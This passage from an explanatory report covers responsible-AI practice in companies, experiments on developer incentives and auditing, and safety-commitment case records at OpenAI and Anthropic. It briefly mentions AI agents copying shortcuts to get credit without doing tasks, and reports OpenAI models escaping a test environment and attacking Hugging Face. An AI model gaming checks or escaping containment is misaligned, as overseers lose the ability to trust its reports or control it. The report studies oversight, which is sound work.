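Responsible AI staff with little formal authority relied on personal relationships, and frequent reorganisations broke these up. One intern had three bosses in three months. Some staff also worried about their careers. One man left a company where he had started the ethics programme because he expected to have to be the whistleblower, without any protection, if a problem appeared close to a launch. Ali and colleagues found that people from marginalised groups often felt this pressure more strongly, partly because many of them had gone into the work after experiencing discrimination. Some employees at AI companies have gone public, but the interviews also describe people who kept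 quiet or left.

By contrast, a director at a large technology company said that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed. He had never consulted its fairness team, and academics had criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. He may have been hiding something, or he may never have heard about the problems, since nothing required his teams to ask about them.

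*The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI*, published by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, draws on interviews with more than 20 AI leaders, ethics officers and executives in industries including finance and health care. They described fairness reviews run by the teams that built the models, and ethics advisers who heard about a product only after it was finished. One practitioner said, "We're rewarded for shipping the model." The article doesn't include counts of how many people reported each problem, but the interviews make it less likely that these problems are limited to a few technology companies.

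### How responsibility moves around

Late review matters less if developers feel responsible for harm themselves, but practitioners interviewed by Orr and Davis thought it reasonable to pass much of that responsibility to others. They understood the technology but felt they had no say over the goals. Clients and executives set those goals, often without understanding the technology. Each group could therefore attribute harm to something that only the other controlled.

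Many practitioners considered the law first, and if a system was legal, they treated its ethics as a vague, secondary question. One thought regulation was useful because it let a chief executive adopt an ethical rule without having to defend it to shareholders. Others relied on their employer's values, including one who called their company highly ethical but could not remember what its motto stood for. Another compared making AI to making guns, because the maker does not decide how the buyer uses the weapon.

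Some of these arguments have merit, since an engineer cannot control every later use of a product. But a practitioner can use all of them at once to assign almost all responsibility to the law, the client and the user. The sample was split evenly between universities, the public sector and private companies, so this way of thinking does not seem to depend on a profit motive.

Staff who buy or use AI also find responsibility unclear. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the United Kingdom for *Trust and Transparency in AI*. Ten saw a need for clearer lines of responsibility, and ten said they had to trust other companies' claims of compliance. Thirteen described a rush to introduce AI without properly considering the risks. Six mentioned a conflict between fairness and profit, though the others may not have brought it up. The researchers found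 participants through their own professional contacts and interviewed no machine learning engineers, so the study is better evidence about customers, support staff and security teams than about the people who train models.

Miller, in *Simultaneous pursuit of accountability for regulatory compliance, financial benefits, and societal impacts*, analysed 164 survey responses from Americans who had worked on at least three AI projects. Respondents chose the duties they believed they answered for from a list of 11, including legal compliance, privacy, energy costs, financial benefits and effects on society. As Miller expected, the answers varied between project owners, managers and team members. They also varied with whether the AI system could act autonomously. She found that compliance, financial benefits and effects on society could coexist as goals of a project, although she had suspected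 that people who answered for financial benefits would be less likely to answer for compliance.

This is partly good news, because it suggests that companies do not always make one group responsible for profit and another for the public interest. But a respondent who ticks both boxes has not said which duty gives way when the two conflict. The problem in the chatbot case arose because the manager was responsible for both the safety test and the launch date.

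Knowledge of the rules also varies by role. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025), in *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, including managers, developers, testers and security specialists. Product managers and requirements analysts, who decide what a system must do, were generally more familiar with AI ethics principles than software testers and security and privacy specialists, except for the principles on data protection and privacy. If this holds inside individual companies, the people best placed to notice a breach may know the rules least well. The survey cannot show whether it does, because it compares people from many companies. Most respondents probably came through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research and could not select them by job.

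Baldwin and colleagues also found that Europeans were less familiar than North Americans with most principles and government initiatives. This seems to conflict with the review, where studies of European practitioners found higher awareness. The difference is partly explained by the topics Europeans knew more about, which were data protection, privacy and the European Union's AI Act. The European studies in the review often mention the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Practitioners apparently learn what the law requires where they work, but not necessarily the broader principles.

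### Practitioners' priorities and the public's

Even if a company gave its responsible AI staff the final word, their priorities might differ from those of the people they are trying to protect. In 2022, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues compared the priorities of AI practitioners with those of a representative sample of Americans and a group of crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. According to Deng and colleagues, the public gave transparency, accountability and privacy higher priority overall than the practitioners did. Practitioners were more likely to put fairness above a system's performance, while the public and the crowdworkers were more inclined to rank safety and privacy above other values.

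The practitioners were more demanding than the public on fairness, so the public was not simply the more cautious group. A well-meaning team that relies on its own judgement in a launch decision may give too little weight to what users care about most. It may also give fairness more weight than users would, which could be good, since a majority can undervalue a harm that falls mainly on a minority.

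Practitioners also disagree among themselves. Four surveys in the review compared how highly practitioners prioritized different values. Privacy came first in all four, but fairness and transparency ranked high in two and low in the other two. Another study found that American practitioners worried that large datasets would worsen racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners were more hopeful that AI would narrow income gaps between regions. In Baldwin and colleagues' survey, women generally emphasized ethics more in their development work than men did. A team's membership can therefore affect which harms it looks for.

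In all these surveys, people rank values when nothing is at stake, so a developer can put privacy first without having to delay a product to protect it.

### How staff win time and money

Responsible AI staff usually cannot order anyone to act, so they look for reasons that managers already accept. They may make the work easier with tools that run inside the software a team already uses, or connect safeguards to something the company wants or fears.

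| Argument | What staff tell managers | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | We need this to stay within the law | No law covers the harm, or paperwork satisfies the law |
| Customer demand | Buyers are asking for it | The people at risk are not the buyers |
| Reputation | A journalist could find out | Nobody is likely to trace the harm to the company |
| Product quality | This will make the product better | The harmful feature is also the profitable one |

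Regulation works best where a company already has lawyers and compliance staff who can use legal risk to justify a budget. In many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, the prospect of regulation was enough to make companies write policies and hire people. Seven of the 15 people in the study by McCormack and colleagues thought fines and orders to stop were at least somewhat useful, although five worried that fines were too low or not effective enough.

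Customers can also influence a company's priorities. In two studies in the review, work on explaining models' decisions gained support once staff could show that customers wanted it. A near-term sale to a specific customer is more persuasive than a general promise of future trust. Customer demand does little, however, for people who are judged by a customer's system without choosing it, such as job applicants.

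Several people interviewed by Rakova and colleagues said that reputation was the main incentive leaders recognised. Some staff asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, found out. Others argued that repairs cost much less before a launch than after. A risk team at a European insurance company worked out what it would cost if the media exposed a biased algorithm, including lost customers and brand damage. An executive told MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that "the conversation changed" once managers saw the figures.

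Some staff avoid moral language. One woman interviewed by Ali and colleagues rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and told them she was there to help make a better product. Another person found out in advance who had the most influence on a team and made sure that person came to the meeting. These methods take skill and time, and the result depends on who is on the product team. Some staff gave up on indifferent teams and worked with interested ones, which probably left the worst products with the least attention.

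Critics object that profit arguments lead to ethics washing, in which ethical statements improve a company's image without changing what it does. Deng and colleagues cite studies of companies that used fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations, or applied ethical practices only where they suited the business. Practitioners in many studies also thought profit arguments produced superficial compliance more often than real change. These arguments share the limit of Jensen's criterion, under which harm to the public counts only as far as it costs the company. Staff who have argued only from profit therefore have no argument against a launch that is profitable despite the harm.

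Ali and colleagues think "ethics washing" is too simple a description, because determined staff do get some products changed, though inconsistently. A real change made for selfish reasons can protect users as well as one made on principle. Profit arguments are probably most useful for harms that also hurt the company.

Legal arguments have a similar weakness. Deng and colleagues compare responsible AI with American anti-discrimination law, as studied by the sociologist Lauren Edelman. Employers responded to vague legal duties by creating personnel procedures, and courts came to treat them as evidence of good conduct even where little else had changed. AI companies could do the same with committees and documents. The reviewers suggest that regulators should require companies to explain their trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they found, because a form alone cannot show this.

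A few companies have changed what they reward. A Nordic energy company added a section on the effects of AI to its performance reviews for data teams. A European telecommunications firm created an award for difficult ethical decisions, such as shelving a promising model because it was unfair. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported both examples from interviews with executives, without figures on whether staff behaved differently afterwards. A performance review probably matters more than an award because it affects everyone on the team, not only the winners.

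### How companies consult people outside

Companies ask the public what it wants more than they used to. Deng and colleagues found that before 2022, practitioners knew they should involve users but seldom did. Since 2023, several studies have described companies that ask users to test products or help with red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

Most contact between AI development teams and users goes through user researchers or customer service staff, who pass on what they hear. It also tends to come after the team has settled the main features, so users can report faults but have little influence over what the product is for. Customer service is a particularly poor way to learn about unfairness, because a person who receives a worse result than someone else may not know it.

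Companies have practical reasons for this. Good specialists are expensive and busy, and in two studies attempts to involve them in testing failed because money was short or schedules conflicted. Managers dislike showing unfinished products to outsiders. Privacy rules can stop a team from sharing patient data with the doctors who are supposed to check the system, or from collecting the information it needs to find users from a particular minority.

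Data annotators, who label the examples many AI systems learn from, are in a worse position to raise problems. They may notice bias in their instructions, since they read them more closely than almost anyone. But they often work for an outside supplier, have tight deadlines and have few ways to reach the team that wrote the instructions.

According to the review, the outsiders companies consult most often are users, specialists and annotators, not people who are affected by a system but never use it. To give outsiders a regular role, some researchers have proposed algorithm review boards, modelled on the committees that approve medical and other research on people. These boards are rare and often lack clear authority or money. Even good consultation would not amount to accountability in Bovens's sense.

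### What self-report can establish

Interviews are sometimes the only way to learn why something happened. Launch forms don't record that an engineer skipped a test to meet a target, or that a reviewer kept quiet because the manager controlled their promotion. Accounts of particular events, such as an intern having three bosses in three months, are more reliable than general opinions because they leave less room for interpretation. Agreement between studies also makes the reports more credible, since practitioners in Australia, Ireland and the United States probably would not all describe unclear responsibility if it were rare.

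Interviews are much less useful for measuring how common a problem is, because the people who agree to talk may differ from those who refuse. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or because company lawyers advised against it. Suppose that exactly 150 people were contacted and that 50 of them had seen a deadline override a serious concern. If 30 per cent of those 50 and 10 per cent of the other 100 agreed to talk, 15 of the 25 interviewees would have seen the problem. That is 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent of everyone contacted. If legal agreements instead discouraged the witnesses from talking, so that 10 per cent of them and 20 per cent of the others agreed, there would still be 25 interviews, but only 20 per cent of the interviewees would have seen the problem.

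Participants also have interests that may shape their answers. Responsible AI staff want larger budgets, which gives them a reason to stress how little support they have, and managers want their companies to look responsible. Reports of growing awareness may partly reflect practitioners learning the expected answers. Interviews also cannot show that an ignored warning was correct, or that heeding it would have led to a safer product. That would require comparing the warning with what happened after release.

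Watching people work avoids some of these problems. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation in 2023. The organisation had a responsible AI team with templates, training and detailed instructions, so it would have looked well prepared to anyone judging it only by its documents.

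The data scientists mostly ignored all this. One of them filled in only the part of a design template on data sources, which she needed for her current task, and skipped the parts on fairness and validation. In the project meetings, participants mentioned responsible AI once, in passing. The observers could not record the sessions and saw only one organisation, and people might have discussed these subjects elsewhere. Still, their observations fit what interviewees at other companies have described, and do not depend on people's accounts of their own conduct.

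Nahar and colleagues also interviewed some of the staff. One developer said she would use the risk assessment templates only if someone made her. Another team filled them in after finishing the work so it could show clients that it had followed the process.

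## Experiments on rules, incentives and inspectors

Interviews suggest that developers put off safeguards when a deadline is near, but only experiments can show what would change this. In an experiment, researchers change one thing, such as a rule or an inspector's pay, and compare people who faced the change with people who did not. The evidence so far suggests that showing developers a written code or reminding them about harm does little to change their conduct, while better data and helpful tools do more. The largest change in honesty came when researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the inspectors, but those inspectors measured pollution in India, not AI.

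### Showing developers a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, publishes a code of ethics intended as a basis for decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code affects the decisions people make. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience, and asked them to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told about half of the participants, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version of it. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards. All participants then read 11 short scenarios and, for each, chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

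The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any scenario, among students or professionals. Two of the scenarios resembled real scandals. In one, the developer could write software that evades a test, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that met pollution limits only during inspections. In the other, the developer could copy company data to a personal drive to work on at home. The table shows how many people chose these options.

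| Choice | Group | Shown the code | Told only about ethical standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write test-evading software | Students | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
| Write test-evading software | Professionals | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |
| Copy the data | Students | 0 of 29 (0%) | 1 of 34 (3%) |
| Copy the data | Professionals | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) |

The experiment rules out a large benefit from the code, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest one. For the test-evading software, the professionals' answers are consistent with the code lowering the share who would write it by up to about 13 percentage points or raising it by up to about 24.

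The experiment also tested a weaker measure than a company could use. Participants saw the code once, and nobody checked whether they followed it. An AI company can train its staff on a guideline and discipline people who break it. On the other hand, the participants had no manager and no launch date, and both would probably make a code less effective.

In a more encouraging side finding, none of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would write the software, while 12 of the other 44 would. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.013), but the students were not randomly assigned to know the story, and those who follow such news may care more about ethics to begin with. A company could easily test whether such stories affect behaviour by giving accounts of past AI failures to a random half of its new staff and comparing the two groups' later decisions.

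### Reminders, better data and tools

Developers who want to avoid harm may not know how. For *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 machine learning engineers to each write a program that predicts people's maths scores from the biographical details on a job application. Most were on a university training course, where the task counted towards their grade, and 60 were freelancers. The researchers tested each program on 20,000 people whose real scores they knew, and on pairs of applicants who differed only in gender.

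They divided the engineers at random into four groups:

- One group received flawed data, from a sample that did not represent the whole population.
- Another received representative data.
- A third received the flawed data and a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The last received the flawed data, the reminder and a short, simple paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

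Within each group, the researchers also varied the rewards for good performance.

Most of the bias came from the flawed data. About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers, who worked longer and responded more strongly to rewards when their data were good. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by making errors less erratic rather than by reducing bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most of those who received it did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

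Apart from the figure of a third, Cowgill and colleagues' workshop summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The direction is still useful to an AI company because it suggests that rewarding engineers for fairness may achieve little if their data is poor. The result fits the models of incentives, in which the best bonus depends on whether one kind of effort makes another more productive.

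The experiment is less informative about harms that are hard to measure. The researchers could compare every prediction with a known score, but nobody has a similar list of correct answers for how a chatbot might hurt people. The engineers on the training course also had only about a year of work experience on average.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that female or minority engineers, or engineers who showed less bias on a psychological test, wrote less biased programs. This is a reason for caution about surveys in which women say they emphasise ethics more. However, averaging the predictions of a man's and a woman's program improved accuracy more than averaging those of two men's programs, because two men's programs were more likely to make the same errors.

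Experiments on AI staff are rare. Deng and colleagues did not identify the two experiments in their review, but at least one of the papers they covered, *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), assigned people at random. It tested a tool that uses AI to suggest possible harms while someone builds a prototype. The 42 participants, all of whom build AI prototypes, used the full tool, a simpler version or a written guide to thinking about harms, with 14 people in each group.

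Participants listed possible harms on their own before and after using the tool or guide. The first time, they considered a program that summarises emails, and the second time, one that summarises articles. People who had used the full tool listed 2.42 more harms on average the second time, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3 more. Both effects are very large, at about 1.2 standard deviations. People who had used the written guide listed 0.14 fewer, possibly because the guide had tired some of them.

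Seven reviewers rated how likely and how severe each harm was, and the average ratings did not change for any group. But the reviewers barely agreed. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The ratings are therefore too unreliable to show whether the extra harms on the longer lists were worth worrying about.

Some participants did change how they thought. One began by thinking about protecting the AI company and ended by thinking about the people using the product. The researchers measured this within a single session, and participants lost nothing by naming a harm. The tool might help a team that has overlooked a problem, but the experiment gives no reason to expect it to help a team that knows about the problem and wants to launch anyway.

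### Arguments and early choices

Responsible AI staff often try to persuade managers by warning them about lawsuits or bad publicity. An experiment by Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) suggests that such arguments work but can lead to worse decisions. Business decision-makers saw randomly chosen arguments about AI and fairness. Arguments that bias in algorithms is inescapable led them to expect more lawsuits and bad publicity, and to abandon AI in favour of human review even when the AI reduced gender and racial gaps and engineers could have improved it further.

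Arguments that compared AI with existing practice had the opposite effect. Managers also responded to arguments that looked scientific, but this helped critics of AI no more than its supporters. The alternative to a flawed system may be a more biased human process, so staff who want better decisions, not just more caution, should compare a product with what people would use without it. The managers in this experiment were deciding whether to adopt AI, and a company that has spent millions developing its own model would probably be harder to persuade.

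It should be easier to persuade a team to drop an idea before it has built anything. *Making the Right Thing*, the workshop study in which practitioners rejected some product ideas on ethical grounds, aimed for a method that would let a team compare 10 to 20 ideas in no more than two hours. Teams considered ethical risks together with technical and financial ones and the risk that nobody would want the product. Comparing ideas probably helps because a team that rejects one still has others to build, whereas a launch committee that rejects a finished product usually has no replacement.

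The workshop had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the same people would have rejected the same ideas in an ordinary meeting. The researchers describe their work as a design exercise, not a scientific experiment. The participants also said they did not often brainstorm new products, so many companies may not hold the kind of meeting where this method would be useful.

### When being held to account improves judgement

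A committee might improve a team's decisions simply because the team knows it will have to explain them. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on this idea in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). In a typical experiment, researchers tell some participants that they will have to justify their judgements, and compare them with participants who don't expect to. Lerner and Tetlock found that the effect depends largely on the audience and the timing.

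When people have to justify their views to an audience whose opinion they know, they tend to move towards that opinion, because agreement is the easiest position to defend. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to look for reasons why they were right. Accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought mainly when people learn about it before they form an opinion and don't know the audience's views. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy and have a legitimate reason to ask.

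People who have to justify how they made a decision tend to weigh the evidence more evenly than people judged only on the result, who may persist with a failing plan to vindicate their original choice. Accountability, even to a good audience, doesn't give people knowledge they lack, and it can make some errors worse. For example, people may give weight to irrelevant details because they want to use all the information available.

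In the chatbot case, the engineer knows that the manager wants to launch, which encourages conformity. If a committee first asks about the test after the rerun, the team will probably defend the new settings. The committee would do better to tell the team before testing begins that it will ask how they chose the number of attempts and whether they changed it. The hardest condition to meet is that people should not know the audience's views, since almost everyone in a company knows that its leaders want to release the product.

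Many of the experiments in Lerner and Tetlock's review took place in laboratories, often with students who would never meet their audience again. Employees depend on their audience for pay and promotion, so they probably feel more pressure to conform. The review does not give a single effect size that a company could use to predict how much a committee would help.

### Who chooses and pays the inspector

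Even an audience that wants accurate answers needs accurate reports. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to pay for an outside audit every year. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But each plant chose its own auditor, and the average price of an audit was about 24,000 rupees. For most plants this was less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so auditors were probably not taking all of them.

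Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system, as reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They studied all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly assigned about half to new rules for two years.

| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
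| Who paid | The plant, at the market price | A central fund, at 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who checked the readings | There was very little checking | Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

To check the auditors' honesty in both groups, the engineers took their own readings of the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. Under the existing system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the legal standard. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention. Auditors under the new system were 23 percentage points less likely to report falsely, a fall of about 80 per cent.

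About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among the plants in the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. More honest reports reduced pollution because the regulator could act on them.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference was not due to better auditors. Higher pay alone is also unlikely to explain it. The new system paid auditors about 21,000 rupees more per plant, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that doing the work properly cost an extra 26,000. Without checks, auditors would on average have made more money by keeping the higher fee and inventing the readings.

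Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. They found some evidence, though not from random assignment, that the second-year bonuses helped. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known to be lenient would win business even if someone checked a few readings. If a central fund paid the auditors and nobody checked their work, a plant could pay them on the side. The known 20 per cent rate also resembles the announced inspection strategy in the theory of inspection games, which can deter cheating only if inspectors keep to it.

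This is the strongest experiment for designing oversight of AI companies, because it used real firms and measured real harm, but several differences limit what it can show about AI companies. Pollution is measured with standard instruments and procedures, whereas the result of an AI safety test can depend heavily on the settings. A second team checking the result would have to use the same settings, or at least know them. In the chatbot case, a random check with ten attempts per request would have found a failure rate near 4.9 per cent instead of the reported 0.5.

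Gujarat also had a regulator that could order plants to accept the new system and cut off electricity to those that polluted too much. An AI company that volunteers for evaluation can usually influence who the evaluators are and what they see. Random assignment is also harder for AI, because few organisations can test the most advanced models, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to assign.

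A company could come closest to this by having someone outside the product team assign its testers, set their pay and repeat some of their tests without warning. It would not need a regulator's approval. This would remove the manager's influence over the engineer in the chatbot case, but a chief executive who wanted the launch could still reverse the arrangement.

### Pressure to produce more

Checks like these take staff time, which is scarce when a company is trying to produce more. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software company that set an unusually clear target. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within 12 months, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company has accepted) per engineer per month. The company gave the researchers records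 of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

Developers chose when to start using AI, so this was not a randomised experiment. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and used co-workers whose AI use had not changed to allow for general trends. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer began using AI and kept rising with experience. The company came close to its target in the tenth month. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the increase, and the additional changes were larger.

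The extra output strained code review, in which someone other than the author checks a change before the company accepts it. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Automated reviewers soon covered more of the changes than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. A reviewer with ten hours a week could spend half an hour on each of 20 changes, but only 15 minutes on each of 40. The company's target measured the extra output but not the loss of human attention.

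Quality did not visibly suffer, as developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before or make more repairs after merging. Automated review may have been good enough to replace much of the human work, or there may have been damage that these measures miss. Developers may not notice a security weakness for years, and a change that makes a chatbot more willing to give dangerous advice might not cause any fault that an engineer would see.

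The study cannot show that the order itself weakened review, because everyone received it on the same date and AI tools were improving at the same time. The company sold customer service software and gave its engineers AI tools without usage limits, so He and colleagues regard its gains as closer to an upper bound than an industry average. An AI developer that doubles its output without adding reviewers should still measure how carefully people review the work, since a count of accepted changes does not measure this.

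### When AI agents do the work

By the end of the study by He and colleagues, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI. Oversight of a development team therefore has to cover both the people and the AI agents that do much of the team's work. The experiments on codes, reminders and accountability tested people, so their results may not apply to agents.

Reviewers also seem to treat agents' work differently from people's. He and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reviewers accepted a smaller share of agents' pull requests, but merged them faster and discussed them more analytically and less socially.

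Agents that work in teams might also copy one another's shortcuts, such as a way to get credit for a task without doing it properly. If they do, a reviewer who catches one agent cheating would also have to check the work of other agents that could see what it did. This would take more human attention, which was already running short at the company He and colleagues studied.

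## Case records: safety commitments under commercial pressure

AI companies have much more to lose by choosing the safe option than participants in most experiments did. A few of their decisions about costly safeguards are now public in enough detail to show who made a promise, what made it expensive and what happened to it. The best-documented cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which made unusually specific promises and attract close attention from reporters. Several of these promises weakened, usually because the company that made them could also reinterpret or rewrite them. Both companies have also delayed or restricted work for safety reasons, though less is known about those decisions.

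### Why OpenAI's board could not keep Sam Altman out

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. It was the board of a nonprofit, so it did not need investors' consent. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, later reporting suggested that the directors thought Altman had misled them, most notably by giving one director the false impression that another wanted a third removed. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and board member, had reportedly listed 20 occasions on which he believed Altman had misled executives. The directors were not enforcing a particular safeguard, but the dispute still matters for safety because part-time directors depend on the chief executive for much of what they know about a launch.

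The board had legal authority over OpenAI, but the people the company could not operate without had more power in practice. About 95 per cent of staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, offered jobs to Altman and to employees who wanted to follow him, so staff could threaten to leave without risking their income. Other investors also pressed for his return. The directors could have refused, but they might then have lost almost all of OpenAI's staff.

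They also did little to win the staff over. The details of their complaint emerged mostly through later reporting, so employees had to judge the dismissal without seeing the evidence. Not everyone who worried about safety supported the board. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling advanced AI, called on the board to resign, though he appears not to have signed the letter.

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after an investigation concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The Washington Post reported that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information, which weakens that finding.

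Boards may still have power over AI companies even though this dismissal failed. Dismissing a popular chief executive is the most drastic thing a board can do, and it united staff, investors and Microsoft against the directors. Delaying one model harms those groups much less, which may be why Zico Kolter's safety committee met no pushback when it asked for delays. The OpenAI Foundation can now replace the company's directors at any time, but it could face a similar revolt if it used that power against a chief executive the staff supported.

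### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. The company promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power. Keeping that promise would leave less computing power for training new models and serving customers.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed the team the same week and said it would spread the work across its other research groups. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, Fortune later reported that the team never received the computing power it was promised.

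In a public reply, reported in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they did not yet know when they would reach their safety standard for releases, and that it was fine if this delayed them. They addressed the charge of rushing products, but not the one about computing power. In August an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

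OpenAI's promise of computing power to its safety team was hard to check from the start. It covered a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, but many people remembered it as a fifth of everything OpenAI had. If the company had 100 units that month and 400 a year later, the team would be due 20 units on the first reading and 80 on the second. OpenAI published no figures, so nobody outside could tell whether it had broken its promise on either reading. A fixed number of chip-hours each quarter, reported to the board, would have been much easier to enforce.

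Leike's account is still strong evidence that safety research lost out in the competition for chips. He ran the team, and he criticised a company he had just left. But he had also lost an argument with its leaders about priorities, and he said the team was "sometimes" short without saying by how much. Transformer counted eight people known for their concern about safety who had recently left. Axios said the departures might reveal a larger split inside OpenAI, but thought it at least as likely that they were the last dissent against a strategy of moving quickly.

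### OpenAI's clause on rivals and its Preparedness team

OpenAI revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. A new clause allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said that before adjusting them it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

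The clause responds to the problem in the race model, in which a careful developer loses to a careless one. But it also lets one company's careless release lower the standard at another. The conditions limit this effect, although OpenAI itself decides whether they are met. If two rivals both adopted such a clause, each could cite the other's last release as a reason to relax its own standard.

The same revision dropped a promise to test versions of a model that OpenAI had trained further in risky subjects, such as bioengineering. Without these tests, a company may underestimate what a model could do after someone gives it extra training. Obsolete reports that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was happy overall to see the framework updated but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report,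 saying it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. The Financial Times also reported that the company had cut safety testing from months to days, which a spokesperson disputed.

OpenAI's Preparedness team was responsible for assessing catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its first head moved to other work in July 2024, and his successor had stepped down by April 2025. Dylan Scandinaro took over in February 2026 after OpenAI hired him from Anthropic.

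In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic model risks at the end of July, weeks after the company's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this in a statement added to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), saying that the team still existed and that research leaders for each kind of risk reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both accounts have senior staff in existing teams now responsible for separate risks, but they differ on whether this means the team was disbanded.

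OpenAI described the reorganisation as streamlining. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Altman had told staff to cut side projects and concentrate on ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also noted a series of departures from the safety teams, including that of the head of ethics, who left after less than a year. The timing makes commercial pressure a plausible cause, but no published document shows that the share sale led to the reorganisation.

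The new structure is reasonable because warnings can go unread in a central team. But it has a common weakness, which is that reviewers inside a product team share its deadlines. Obsolete had already quoted a former employee who could never tell what OpenAI had promised on safety, whether it had kept those promises, or who was working on them. Dividing the work further could make that worse unless one named person still has to approve the whole assessment.

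### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy was a set of commitments that if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, Anthropic would need certain safeguards before going further. Anthropic acknowledged that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models improved faster than its safeguards. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which Anthropic wrote for the British government, described the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

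Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed it. The table compares the new version with version 2.2, from May 2025.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If required safeguards are not ready | Anthropic "will restrict model deployment and further scaling" | Anthropic may continue, but must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk |
| Strong protection against theft by states | Anthropic's own commitment at higher levels of ability | A recommendation for the whole industry |
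| If rivals have weaker safeguards | A footnote let Anthropic lower its own | Anthropic makes no general promise to delay |
| If Anthropic has a clear lead, or all close rivals are safe | No separate rule | Anthropic will delay as needed to meet a stated standard |
| Final decision on risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and trust if rivals' risks play a major part in the argument |

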